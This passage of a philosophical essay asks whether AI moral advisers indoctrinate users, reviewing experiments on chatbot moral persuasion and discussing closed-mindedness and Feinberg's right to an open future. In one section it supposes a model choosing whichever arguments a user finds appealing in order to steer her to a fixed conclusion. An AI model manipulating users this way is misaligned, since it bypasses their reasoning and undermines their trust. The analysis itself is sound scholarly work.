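Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two ways of deferring to AI systems that outperform human experts, for instance at reading medical scans. On one view, the system's output should replace the user's own reasons, because mixing in her less reliable judgement would only add errors. Lange prefers to treat the output as one weighty reason among the user's others. He would have her defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but hold back if the question lies outside the area in which people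 have validated the system, if the system has shown bias or repeated errors, if an equally reliable authority disagrees with it, or if she has reasons of her own that it probably did not consider.

Lange is writing about expert subjects, not ethics, but a user who followed his advice would rarely defer to an AI about whether eating meat is wrong. Nobody has validated a model's answers to that question, and thoughtful advisers disagree about it. Tennant and colleagues also found that verdicts change with the order of the user's points, which is evidence of repeated error. Moral deference would be unwise here, whether or not it is always wrong.

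### Do people follow the reasons or the recommendation?

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on how adults in the United Kingdom respond to moral advice from AI. The experiments used everyday dilemmas between a selfish and an unselfish option. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then discovers that he could get $300 for it online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point slider.

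#### A philosopher's name or ChatGPT's

In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice. GPT-4o wrote the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read unselfish advice. The stated source made no detectable difference, although participants rated the advice attributed to the philosopher as more reliable (58 against 51 out of 100).

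The name may still have some effect. Based on the published figures, the difference in how persuasive the advice was under the two names has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself. The researchers also had no answers from before people read the advice, so they could compare groups but not tell whether any individual had changed their mind.

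#### A good record or a bad one

The second experiment filled that gap. Its 490 participants each answered one of two dilemmas, then tried out GPT-4o, presented to them as "AdviceAI". The researchers instructed it to give useful advice in half of the conditions and advice that only looked useful in the rest. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who were not doing their share, the bad version suggested daily sessions of interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants noticed the difference in quality, rating the good version 38 on average and the bad version −33, on a scale from −50 to 50.

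All of them then saw their original dilemma with a piece of the advice from the first experiment, and answered again. The average answer moved by 18.5 points. Selfish and unselfish advice drove answers about 24 points apart among people who had used the good version, and about 29 points apart among those who had used the bad one. The difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance, so the bad version was apparently as persuasive as the good one.

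After seeing the final piece of advice, people who had used the bad version raised their rating of its quality from −33 to about 1, so its bad reputation had partly faded by the time they gave their second answer. They still trusted it much less than the other group trusted the good version, and said they were less willing to follow it.

#### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The third experiment, with 663 participants, is the most important for the method criterion because it varied the reasons participants were given. Everyone used the good version of AdviceAI, and it always recommended the selfish option. One group read the usual arguments, for instance that the extra $100 would be useful and the uncle would probably understand. A second group read only the recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma as padding. A third read absurd arguments, such as that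 laptops become sentient and might feel unappreciated if sold for $200.

Across the first two groups, the average answer moved about 8 points towards the advice, from 25.3 to 16.9, where 50 is completely unselfish. Most people probably still sided with the uncle. Good reasons were not detectably more persuasive than no reasons. People who saw the bare recommendation moved about 7 points towards it, while those who saw absurd reasons moved about 7 points away. The researchers had not predicted this backlash and advise caution about it.

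Removing the good reasons did not detectably make the advice less persuasive, which suggests that people were responding to the recommendation itself. They did not follow it blindly, since nonsense put them off. Landes and colleagues think that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and follow it if nothing looks wrong.

People's own accounts do not settle whether the method bypassed their reason. Those who read good reasons reported more rethinking as a result than the other groups did, but their answers had not moved detectably further than those of people who read no reasons. We should therefore be cautious about the woman's belief that the argument convinced her. Landes and colleagues, who ran the earlier experiment on sacrificing one person to save five, reported a similar result in 2026. They showed people ChatGPT's recommendation with or without a short justification, and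 the justification made no difference to how persuasive the recommendation was.

### Other explanations

The most plausible rival explanation is that people in the second group supplied the missing reasons themselves. The restatement of the dilemma gave both prices, and people don't need an AI to explain why $300 is better than $200. The recommendation may have led them to give more weight to a reason they already had. In that case they were using their own judgement, even though the text they read contained no argument. To rule this out, researchers would need dilemmas in which the important reason is hard to think of. The woman's question may be like that, if she did not know how farm animals live.

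Some participants may also have wanted the money from the start but hesitated to say so. An adviser that recommends the selfish option makes this easier to admit. That would explain why a recommendation without reasons was enough, and these participants would have changed the answer they were willing to give without changing their view of what is right. The third experiment used only selfish advice, so it did not test whether people would accept unselfish advice as readily without reasons.

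The good reasons may also have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. If the first two groups were about equal in size, the averages imply a shift of roughly 10 points with good reasons and 7 without. This gap could be due to chance or to a modest effect of the reasons. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is more than 8 points on this slider.

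Deference is still a good explanation of the results, and it does not have to be total. Landes and colleagues count someone as deferring if she gives the advice considerable weight, even if she also has other reasons. The way people seem to decide when to defer is more worrying. Sensible deference depends on how reliable the adviser is, but in these experiments neither the adviser's name nor its record had a detectable effect, even though people noticed both. People would have been using their reason if they had followed AdviceAI because it had been right before, but following it just as readily after the potted plants is much harder to defend.

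### Advisers that share the user's reasons

People care about reasons when they choose an adviser. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026) used a questionnaire to find out which values each participant ranked higher, such as caring for others or personal success, then showed them eight dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One recommended the option the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option but argued from the opposing value. The third argued from the participant's values but recommended the other option.

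Participants most often chose to ask the third adviser, in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for the one that matched them on both counts and 29 per cent for the one that matched only their decision. The researchers suggest that people may want to hear an alternative if it starts from something they care about. The preference weakened when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks. Participants were also more reluctant to use any adviser when it had more control. They declined all three in 12 per cent of choices about consulting one and in 38 per cent of choices about letting one act for them.

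This does not contradict Landes and colleagues, because choosing whom to ask is different from changing one's mind. The study did not measure whether anyone's view of a dilemma changed. It also used a general questionnaire to infer what each person's values favoured, without asking what that person would decide.

How the researchers built the replies matters more for the method criterion. For each dilemma, they had a model argue for both options from both values. When the question was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay in and prepare for work, one reply said that going would show that you care about her. Another said that caring about her also means not wearing yourself out, so you should stay at home. If a model can argue from a user's own values to either conclusion, she learns little from finding its argument appealing. A developer could fix the conclusion in advance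 and let the model find whichever reasons a particular user likes best. The transcript would contain only arguments, even though the model had chosen them to draw her to that conclusion.

### When the argument did no work

The woman thought the adviser's argument over, found no objection and changed her view. But if she would have changed it just as readily had the adviser said only "Yes, it's wrong," the argument made no difference.

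We do not blame a textbook when a reader skips its reasons, and the same defence applies to the adviser. It gave the learner relevant reasons and did nothing to stop her weighing them. An adult may decide not to think hard about a question, and an adviser cannot do that thinking for her. If the adviser had no cause to expect that she would skip the reasons, she bypassed her own judgement.

But the case is different for a developer that knows how people read such answers. If most users check only that the argument looks respectable and then adopt the verdict, they are changing their minds mainly because the adviser said so. They do not notice this because the argument lets them feel that they have been reasoning. Giving an argument therefore does not by itself clear the adviser of bypassing their reason.

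Hills's account suggests a way to tell whether the woman understood the argument. If she did, she should be able to explain it to her sister and apply it to cases the adviser never mentioned, such as eggs from caged hens or a wild deer her cousin shot. She may decide that the deer is different because it lived well until it was killed. If she has to ask the adviser about each case, she is relying on its word, however good its argument was.

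A developer could test this on many volunteers by showing some the argument without the verdict and others the verdict without the argument. If the argument alone persuades people, and they can use it on new cases, the adviser is working through their reason. If only the verdict moves them, the developer should have the adviser leave the verdict out when the question is open, or ask the user questions instead. In the woman's case, the adviser had already gone wrong by presenting a contested answer as settled. The argument would answer the further charge of bypassing her reason only if it helped to change her mind, and her sense of having been convinced is not enough to show that it did.

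## Closed minds and lasting changes of view

Under the outcome criterion, teaching is indoctrination if it leaves the learner closed-minded, which means unable or unwilling to revise a belief when someone gives her good reason to. We can apply this criterion even if nobody can find out what changed the woman's mind about meat, because it depends on the state she is in now. Suppose her sister offers a good defence of eating animals that have lived well. Whether the woman thinks it over or refuses to hear it decides whether the adviser indoctrinated her.

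### What makes a mind closed

Seminar notes from Pomona College quote a 2009 chapter in which Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena argue that indoctrination is wrong because it is incompatible with understanding and autonomy. They argue that a teacher who exploits her power over pupils by "instilling close-minded belief" violates the intellectual self-rule that pupils are entitled to as rational beings. Callan and Arena define indoctrination partly by this outcome, but they also mention a distortion in the teaching and a teacher who cares too much about getting particular beliefs across. The outcome explains why these other features matter, because a distorted lesson that left everyone as able to think as before would only be a bad lesson.

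One student in the seminar asked whether nearly all religious education would then count as indoctrination. Another answered that many religious people consider questioning an important part of their faith. That seems right, because under this criterion a religious school indoctrinates only the pupils it leaves unable to question what it taught them.

Battaly (2018) defines closed-mindedness as being unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. Dogmatism is the familiar kind, in which the options are alternatives to what the person already believes. Battaly does not think closed-mindedness is always a vice. It can even be a virtue in a hostile environment, and someone living under a dictatorship may do well to ignore state radio. Ranalli raises a similar difficulty about people who refuse to take climate change denial seriously, since their dogmatism seems harmless.

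Closed-mindedness can be harmful even when the belief is true. The inmates of the Darwinist camp have closed minds, though what they believe is true. A climate scientist who ignores a sceptical blog is different because she would take good contrary evidence seriously. If satellites began to show the planet cooling, she would want to know why, whereas the inmates would go on reciting. Since open-minded people also ignore bad arguments, we can only tell whether someone is closed-minded by knowing how she would respond to good ones.

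Chris Ranalli, in *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* (2022), adds the requirement that the learner's closed-minded belief must result from "epistemically insulating content", meaning content that includes the idea that seriously considering the alternatives is reprehensible. "Eating meat is wrong" does not include this idea, but "Eating meat is wrong, and only callous people look for excuses" does. On his account, the belief need not be false or ideological, and the teacher need not bypass anyone's reason, so a school could indoctrinate its pupils into liberal democracy as well as into fascism.

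The publisher's description of a later book, *The Philosophy of Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2025), lists technological systems among the sources of indoctrination, along with institutions, ideologies and individuals. An AI adviser could therefore be a source of indoctrination even if nobody intended it to be. Searching a model's answers for remarks like the one about callous people would be much easier for a developer than examining users' minds. But finding such a remark would not show that it had closed anybody's mind, since some readers will laugh at it.

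Indoctrination may also damage more than a single belief. Raimondi (2021) argues in *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination* that an indoctrinator instils a defective pattern of responding to reasons that preserves and reinforces itself. A cult member may learn, for example, that critics attack the leader because they fear him. Each new criticism then strengthens her belief in him, and better criticisms strengthen it more.

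Lopez (2013), in *The Nature of Indoctrination and Its Role in a Proper Education*, similarly holds that successful indoctrination shapes in advance how a person approaches evidence, and that it concerns values at least as much as beliefs. But he thinks education cannot do without indoctrination, and he discusses law school as a moderate case. A law student learns to read every document for whatever helps her client, but she can stop reading that way when she sits on a jury. Shaping someone's approach to evidence therefore seems objectionable only if she can no longer recognise a good reason when she needs to.

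### Two people who test the criterion

Suppose a school makes a boy recite a creed every morning and punishes questions. At eighteen he defends every line of it and refuses to read its critics. At twenty-five he gives it up. His mind was closed at eighteen even though it later opened, just as a leg that has healed was once broken. If indoctrination required a permanently closed mind, the school would not have indoctrinated him, and whether it had wronged him at eighteen would depend on what he did seven years later, which is hard to believe.

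How he left the creed also matters. If a critic's argument persuaded him, his mind was probably not completely closed. But he may have left because he fell in love with an outsider. Raimondi argues that trying to correct indoctrination with ordinary teaching may only polarise people further, and she suggests influencing their feelings and making them aware of how they reason. If she is right, someone can leave a creed while still unresponsive to arguments against it. He may even keep the defective pattern after dropping the belief, for example by refusing to open a book by a believer.

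His classmate sat through the same lessons and believed none of it. The school tried to close the classmate's mind and failed, so it did not indoctrinate him under the outcome criterion. We need the intention or method criterion to explain what the school did wrong in his case.

The other awkward case is someone nobody taught, such as a man who decided at twenty, without discussing it with anyone, that vegetarians are fools, and has not listened to one since. Witmer (2023) finds it plausible that many people start out inclined to be uncritical and dogmatic, so an institution need not be to blame. Raimondi thinks the defective pattern also appears on its own in echo chambers and in what she calls "sticky beliefs". For her, indoctrination differs because a manipulator seeks the pattern for his own purposes.

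That would bring intention back in. We can exclude the stubborn man by requiring only that teaching caused the closed-mindedness or made it worse. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017), which defends an account of whole systems instead of single teachers, likewise counts reinforcing closed-mindedness as well as producing it. A chatbot that agreed with the man that vegetarians are fools might make him more closed-minded. To show that it had, we would have to compare him with similar people who had not used it. Counting closed-minded people among an AI's users would prove little, because many of them would have been closed-minded anyway.

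### Twenty dilemmas and two chatbots

Some researchers have begun to make such comparisons, though for changes of view rather than closed-mindedness. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Pengzhao Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, and the other reasoned as utilitarians do, from whatever would do the most good overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again, alone.

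In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces the best result, so a rule against harm conflicts with concern for consequences. In the other ten, a similar act does too little good to be worth the harm, so both considerations count against it. The researchers calculated two scores from the answers, using a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013. Let C be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when both considerations count against them, and I the share she rejects when the two conflict. Her utilitarian score U and her rule-based score D are then

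U = C − I

D = I ÷ (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts when both considerations count against them, and six of the ten when they conflict, has a utilitarian score of 0.3 and a rule-based score of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. Two scores can show that a person cares a great deal about both rules and consequences, which a single scale couldn't show.

Straight after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based reasoning than the other group. The utilitarian chatbot's group scored 0.98 higher on utilitarian reasoning. A difference of 0.90 means the average person in the higher-scoring group scored above roughly 82 per cent of the other. Two weeks later, the differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which understates it, since about two fifths of the difference in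 rule-based scores had gone.

Everyone in this experiment talked to one of the chatbots, so there was no untreated group. This cannot explain why the two groups diverged, but it makes it harder to tell how much of each group's change its chatbot caused. Of the 160 people recruited, 34 did not finish, and those who found their chatbot irritating may have been more likely to drop out.

Reusing the same dilemmas is a more serious weakness. A person who settled on an answer during the discussion could remember it two weeks later and give it again, without having changed how she thinks about anything else. Lyu and colleagues regard the gap as long enough to limit this, but moral dilemmas are often memorable, and these participants had talked each one over before answering.

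The second experiment partly avoids the problem, because it included questions that the chatbots had not raised. The researchers assigned 274 Americans to the rule-based chatbot, the utilitarian one or no chatbot. Compared with people who had no chatbot, the rule-based group scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rules, and the utilitarian group scored 0.67 higher on consequences. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies on seven-point scales, including legal euthanasia, compulsory organ donation and a ban on most private guns.

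Lyu and colleagues estimated how much the chatbots had changed these ratings through their effect on people's moral scores. The rule-based chatbot raised rule-based scores, which appeared to lower agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for each of the 11, mostly by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The largest effect was on a policy guaranteeing free choice about abortion. The researchers had expected something like this, because people who think in terms of rules may not want to take part in any change that could break one. They found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot.

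These estimates are weaker evidence than the changes in the scores themselves. The researchers could randomly assign chatbots but not rule-based scores, and people with high scores may oppose abortion for other reasons, such as their religion. The participants also rated the policies in the same session, so we do not know how long any effect on their politics lasted. Still, if the result is right, a conversation about one moral question can influence a person's answers to others, as may have happened to the woman who asked about meat.

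### Ratings that would have moved anyway

Yue Teng and colleagues used shorter conversations in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young adults, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes his relative despite her poor work, and in another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot tried to change the participant's rating of the act in four of the conversations and chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs, in the other four. Participants rated each act again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

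The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one of the two at random if it was exactly 5. Ratings that began above 5 fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings that began below 5 rose from an average of 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, though only 26 people gave such ratings. The average rating of the acts that the chatbot did not discuss hardly changed.

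Some of this apparent persuasion would have happened without any argument. People do not give the same rating every time. Someone who would normally give the manager a 6 may give him an 8 on a day when her own boss has annoyed her. Researchers who select high ratings will include many of these 8s, and on average they will be lower next time even if nobody has argued for leniency. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The chatbot always argued towards the other side of the midpoint, which was the direction the rating was likely to move anyway. The steady average for the undiscussed acts does not rule this out, because high ratings going down and low ratings going up can cancel out.

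Teng and colleagues tried to rule this out by dividing the ratings of undiscussed acts into those above and below 5. Neither group changed detectably in the few minutes between the first and second ratings, while the ratings of discussed acts did, so the immediate effect is probably real. But two weeks later the high ratings of undiscussed acts had also fallen, as expected from regression to the mean.

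Teng and colleagues think this supports their claim that the persuasion lasted, because the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not fall significantly further. It could equally mean that the two sets of high ratings were reaching about the same level. To find out, we would compare how far each set fell from the first rating to the last, but they do not report that comparison.

They also say that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, which is doubtful. Their reported effect sizes look like standard deviations of the changes. Dividing the average changes among the 26 people by those figures gives effects of about 0.79 and then 0.65 for strictness, and 0.54 and then 0.51 for leniency. These values fit the published significance tests and show no strengthening. The researchers also found no significant difference between the second and third ratings.

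The phrase "moral values" in the title also somewhat overstates what changed. In a pilot study, people's average confidence in their ratings of these acts was between about 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9, so the chatbot was mostly arguing about acts people were unsure how to judge. The researchers conclude that participants were unaware of its influence because they found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the harmless one. But participants could have noticed that the chatbot was trying to change their minds and still liked it.

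### A shift that faded within half an hour

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment from September 2026 in which 200 American adults wrote advice for people with real dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each. For the second dilemma, three groups of 50 first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people think without recommending anything. A fourth group read a fixed, AI-written text setting out the considerations.

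Compared with the readers, all three discussion groups moved towards values concerned with their own interests, such as achievement, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. They did not report a comparable fall in concern for others. They also spent nearly four minutes longer on this part than the readers, which may have caused some of the shift. The shift faded quickly. A typical session took 29 minutes in all, and the difference from the readers had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which the groups handled without AI.

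Chatbots may have lasting effects only when someone instructs them to persuade, but the studies also differed in how they followed up. Lyu and Teng and their colleagues asked people about the same cases again, whereas Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questionnaire items each time, so nobody could repeat a remembered answer. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by using new cases to follow up on persuasive conversations.

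A brief shift in priorities can still do harm if a person acts on it before it fades, for instance by accepting the job in another city. But it can hardly be indoctrination under the outcome criterion, since her earlier priorities return without anyone arguing her out of the new ones.

### Lasting is not the same as closed

Lyu and colleagues take the two-week result as a sign that people internalised the chatbots' arguments and were not just going along with them. Persistence is reasonable evidence of that, since two weeks later there was no chatbot to agree with. But people also internalise good arguments, so a lasting change of view doesn't show that a mind has closed. A woman who gave up meat ten years ago because of a book may have held her view ever since and still be ready to give it up if someone shows her that the book was wrong. A closed mind can also be temporary, as when someone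 comes home from a rally unwilling to consider any objection but loses interest within days.

Psychologists who study attitudes make a related distinction between persistence and resistance, as in Curtis Haugtvedt and Richard Petty's 1992 paper on "the persistence and resistance of attitude changes". An attitude persists if it is still there later, and it resists if it survives an attack. Lyu, Teng, Rahman and their colleagues measured whether people's answers changed and, in all but Lyu's second experiment, whether they had changed back after a delay. None of their experiments tested whether the new view would survive a good argument against it.

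If anything, the results suggest that people were easily swayed, which is nearly the opposite of having a closed mind. Within an hour, participants in Hong Kong became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending on which way the chatbot pushed them. Landes and colleagues likewise found that people followed a recommendation given without reasons. Someone who changes her mind this easily may change it back after talking to another chatbot. That is still a poor way to form moral views, and a critic could call it a failure of autonomy.

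Resisting an argument would not be enough to show that someone has a closed mind either. A woman who has thought carefully about farm animals will resist a silly argument for eating them, and she should. Her mind is closed if a strong argument affects her no more than a silly one.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

To measure closed-mindedness, researchers would need people who had come to the same view in different ways. They could recruit several thousand adults who think eating meat is acceptable and ask them on two separate days to rate how wrong it is from 0 to 100. Averaging the two ratings would reduce the random error that causes regression to the mean. A randomly chosen half of the participants would then discuss the question with an AI adviser that argues against eating meat, and the other half would read an essay making the same case. The essay should be about as persuasive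 as the adviser, because people whose views have moved further have more room to move back.

Two weeks later, the researchers would randomly divide each half again. Some people would read the best defence of eating meat that informed writers can produce, some would read a weak one, and some would read about gardening. The gardening readers would show how far ratings drift back without a defence of eating meat. A panel whose members disagree about meat should decide beforehand which defence is strong, since convinced vegetarians might not recognise a strong one.

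Suppose that, after subtracting the drift, the strong defence moves the essay readers back by 9 points and the feeble one by 2, so they are responding to the quality of the argument. If people who talked to the adviser move back by only 2 points in both cases, the adviser has left them more closed-minded than the essay left its readers. If they move back by 9 points in both cases, they also fail to distinguish good arguments from bad, but this time because they are too easily persuaded.

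Some might even become surer that eating meat is wrong, a real possibility given Raimondi's warning about polarisation. It would be a worrying sign if this happened mainly among the adviser's users, in response to the strong defence.

The main comparison should include everyone, whether or not the adviser or the essay persuaded them. An adviser may persuade different kinds of people than an essay does, so comparing only the people who were persuaded would lose the benefit of random assignment. But those are the people we most want to know about, so the researchers should also compare them separately, matching them on their initial views and how much those views changed.

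A person can also have a good reason for not changing her mind. If the adviser had already explained the best defence of eating meat to her, reading it again would tell her nothing new. The researchers should therefore ask whether she has heard the argument before and how she would answer it. They could also let her choose between reading another defence of eating meat and reading something that agrees with her. Someone who never chooses the defence, and cannot describe it in terms its supporters would accept, has probably stopped considering it.

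Such an experiment would have to be large, because it compares two differences. The researchers would need about 3,100 people across the four groups that read a defence of meat alone to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation. That is feasible, since the trial by Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 participants.

But one conversation may well be too little to close anyone's mind. Schools that indoctrinate have years to do it, and the users most at risk are probably those who ask the same adviser for moral verdicts every week. A developer could study long-term use by giving volunteers different versions of its model for several months, one that presents the objections to its own view and another that leaves them out. If both groups responded equally well to a strong counter-argument at the end, the developer would have much better grounds than a single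 chat could provide for saying that its model does not close people's minds.

If one version did leave people less able to listen, the researchers would owe them help. Simply telling them that the adviser had misled them would require them to trust another authority. Witmer recommends raising questions about specific details of the argument, so that the person sees for herself what is wrong with it and is better able to think critically next time.

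## The right to an open future

A child can grow up able to weigh any argument even though other people have already decided most of her life. A girl whose parents taught her only to farm can consider with an open mind whether to become a doctor, but she does not know the chemistry she would need. She is not closed-minded, so her parents have done nothing wrong under the outcome criterion. In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", the American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a different reason for objecting to such an upbringing.

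### Rights held in trust

Feinberg sorted rights according to who can have them. Adults and children share some, such as the right not to be assaulted. Only adults have others, such as the right to choose a religion, because using them takes judgement that children have not yet developed. A third group belongs mainly to children. It includes rights to food, shelter and care, which children have because they depend on adults. It also includes what Feinberg called "rights-in-trust", which together make up the right to an open future.

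Feinberg thought that adults can violate a child's rights years before she is able to use them. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down a public pavement, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to walk there. In his view, for each decision that an adult is entitled to make for herself, a child has a right that others keep the decision open until she is grown.

Feinberg based the right to an open future on self-determination and self-fulfilment, and saw a difficulty with both. Parents are supposed to act for the sake of the adult their child will become, but the upbringing they give helps to form that adult. If they raise a girl to love music, the woman who later thanks them is partly their work. Feinberg's answer was that heredity and early surroundings give a child certain leanings before anyone has thought about her education, and that her parents should respect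 those leanings. Millum replies in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that most people would criticise parents who left their child's moral feelings to develop by themselves. A shy child may also benefit from parents who make her practise talking to people.

### The Amish case

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen, although Wisconsin required attendance until sixteen. The parents wanted to prepare them for farming and life in the Amish community. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) recounts how the justices differed. William Douglas thought that one of the children, fifteen-year-old Barbara, had a right to be heard because it was her future. She might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and would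 then have to break with Amish tradition. Byron White sided with the parents, but said the case would have been different if their religion had forbidden all schooling.

Feinberg accepted White's reasoning, although his own argument seemed to favor Douglas. He wrote that an education that fits a child for only one way of life irrevocably closes off the others, and that a boy educated this way may become a pious Amish farmer but will find it difficult to become an engineer or a doctor. But the difference between eight and ten years of school seemed to him minor for the child and possibly crucial to the sect's survival.

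Bandman finds this inconsistent. He asks how many children who miss the ninth and tenth grades return for the last two, which colleges normally require. If very few do, the difference is not minor. The other half of the reasoning is even harder to defend. A trustee who spent a girl's inheritance to keep the village church open would have betrayed her, even if the sum was small and the church would otherwise have closed. If adults hold Barbara's right in trust for her, they should not use it to benefit the sect.

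### Why nobody can keep every option open

Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach adulthood with as many opportunities as possible. Claudia Mills objected in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003) that parents cannot simply maximise a child's options, because pursuing one life in depth closes others. A girl who practises the violin four hours a day from the age of five may be able to play professionally at twenty-five, while one who starts at fifteen almost certainly will not be able to. But the girl who started at five will have had little time for gymnastics. If her parents let her try a bit of everything instead, they close off every career that requires an early start.

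The same is true of religious communities. An Amish girl has fewer careers open to her than a girl in Milwaukee, but she also has a settled place in her community that an outsider could hardly acquire at thirty. We cannot tell whose future is more open just by counting options.

Millum objects that Feinberg's argument, if it worked, would give children more rights than they plausibly have. The argument starts from the rights of adults, which protect an enormous number of choices, including publishing a newspaper and broadcasting one's opinions on television. If children were entitled to grow up with the means to do all of these things, their parents or the state would go bankrupt. Millum also considers a narrower right that only forbids parents to close options. In one example, a sect admits only people who were baptised as infants, and Graeme refuses its leader's offer to baptise his baby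 daughter at home for free. In another, Shamina moves to a new city for work, where her son's school has no music lessons and teaches one language fewer than his old one. Both parents have closed an option for good, or nearly so, but neither seems to have violated a child's rights.

Millum also thinks the argument itself fails. Cutting off anyone's legs is a terrible assault, so our horror at doing this to a baby does not show that children have a special right concerning the future. The baby also loses the capacity to walk, which is much worse than losing some of the places she might have walked to. Someone may be allowed to make a choice for a child even if nobody may make it for her once she is grown. Millum argues that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would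 refuse tomorrow.

The pen example does not fully support Millum's argument. Amitabh's permission counts because he is competent to give it, whereas a baby has made no decision that could outweigh her later ones. A surgeon who must operate on an unconscious stranger has good reason to consider what the patient will want to be able to do after waking. Parents have a similar reason to consider what their daughter may want at twenty-five, though the comparison does not establish how much weight they should give to those future wishes.

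Most philosophers who use Feinberg's phrase want something more modest than the widest possible range of options for the child. In *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006), Mianna Lotz concludes that parents owe a child a range of feasible and valuable options, and the skills to think critically about them. Millum finds modest claims like this plausible but says that Feinberg's argument cannot support them. Someone has to decide which options are valuable enough, and a list of adult rights doesn't help with that decision.

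His dilemma is therefore that the ambitious version of the right is absurd and the modest version lacks independent support. In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) extends the criticism to both the negative right, which forbids interference, and the positive right, which requires others to provide something. He finds no compelling argument for either. He thinks that when people cite the right and reach a justified conclusion, the child's interests or other, undisputed rights already explain it.

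### Protecting the ability to change course

The best reply to Mills and Millum is that the right should protect the child's ability to revise her view of how to live, rather than the number of options open to her. The violinist's parents may close off gymnastics, but they may not bring her up so that at twenty-five she cannot consider giving up the violin. This version of the right avoids Mills's objection, because a person can pursue one life in depth and still be able to leave it, and it condemns neither Graeme nor Shamina.

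Millum expects a version this weak to settle very little, because hardly any philosophers deny that children should grow up able to think for themselves. But people who accept that claim can still disagree about what it requires. Millum cites a 1996 critique of the Yoder ruling by Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro, who argue that children have a claim to an education that lets them reflect critically on their values. He grants that their argument shows people may not fully recognise what this claim implies. If Barbara needed the ninth and tenth grades to learn how to question the life her parents had planned, then even the weak version counts against the ruling.

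Millum's complaint that the right adds nothing to ordinary interests is harder to answer. Being able to revise one's values is an ordinary interest, and we could protect it without mentioning an open future. Feinberg's phrase is still a useful reminder that a child may be harmed in ways that the adult they become has most reason to complain about.

On this reading, parents remain largely free to pass on their values. Feinberg said early in his essay that we expect them to do so, by example and precept, though he later seemed more doubtful. Millum argues that the right should not cover this. An adult's rights do not forbid others to influence her preferences, so parents cannot violate those rights in advance by influencing a child's. He still thinks parents can act wrongly in other ways, such as by instilling racial prejudice or brainwashing a child until she cannot think for herself. Parents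 who tell their daughter that eating meat is wrong leave her future open if she can later question whether they were right.

#### Clayton's stricter rule

Matthew Clayton thinks this leaves parents too free. In *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing* (2013), he argues that parents act illegitimately if they enrol a child in a religion that is controversial in their society, even if they also teach her to think critically about it. He applies the same rule to other "comprehensive" ideals, meaning controversial views about what makes a life go well, such as which occupations or kinds of family are worth choosing. Atheist parents also break this rule if they encourage a young child to reject religion.

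Clayton compares parents to the state. People do not choose the state they are born into, and it can force them to do things. Many liberals therefore hold that it should act only on principles that every citizen can endorse, which prevents it from promoting a religion. Children do not choose their parents either, and parents also force them to do things, so Clayton thinks parents should follow the same rule.

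Unlike adult citizens, whose convictions the state can override, a toddler has no convictions yet. Clayton answers that the child will have them later and may then object to what her parents made her do. Her parents cannot predict what she will come to believe, because people who think freely about religion reach different conclusions. He thinks they have a weighty reason to bring her up without a creed, since they can do so perfectly adequately. This explains why a judgement that the child cannot yet make should matter now, which is a version of the step that Millum could not find in Feinberg's argument.

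But people can also regret lacking a religious upbringing. Graeme's daughter may wish at thirty that he had let the sect baptise her. Another woman may join a church as an adult and envy her cousins, who have known the prayers since they were three. Clayton can reply that nobody made these women serve a purpose they now reject. That difference is real, but it may not always matter more than what they missed.

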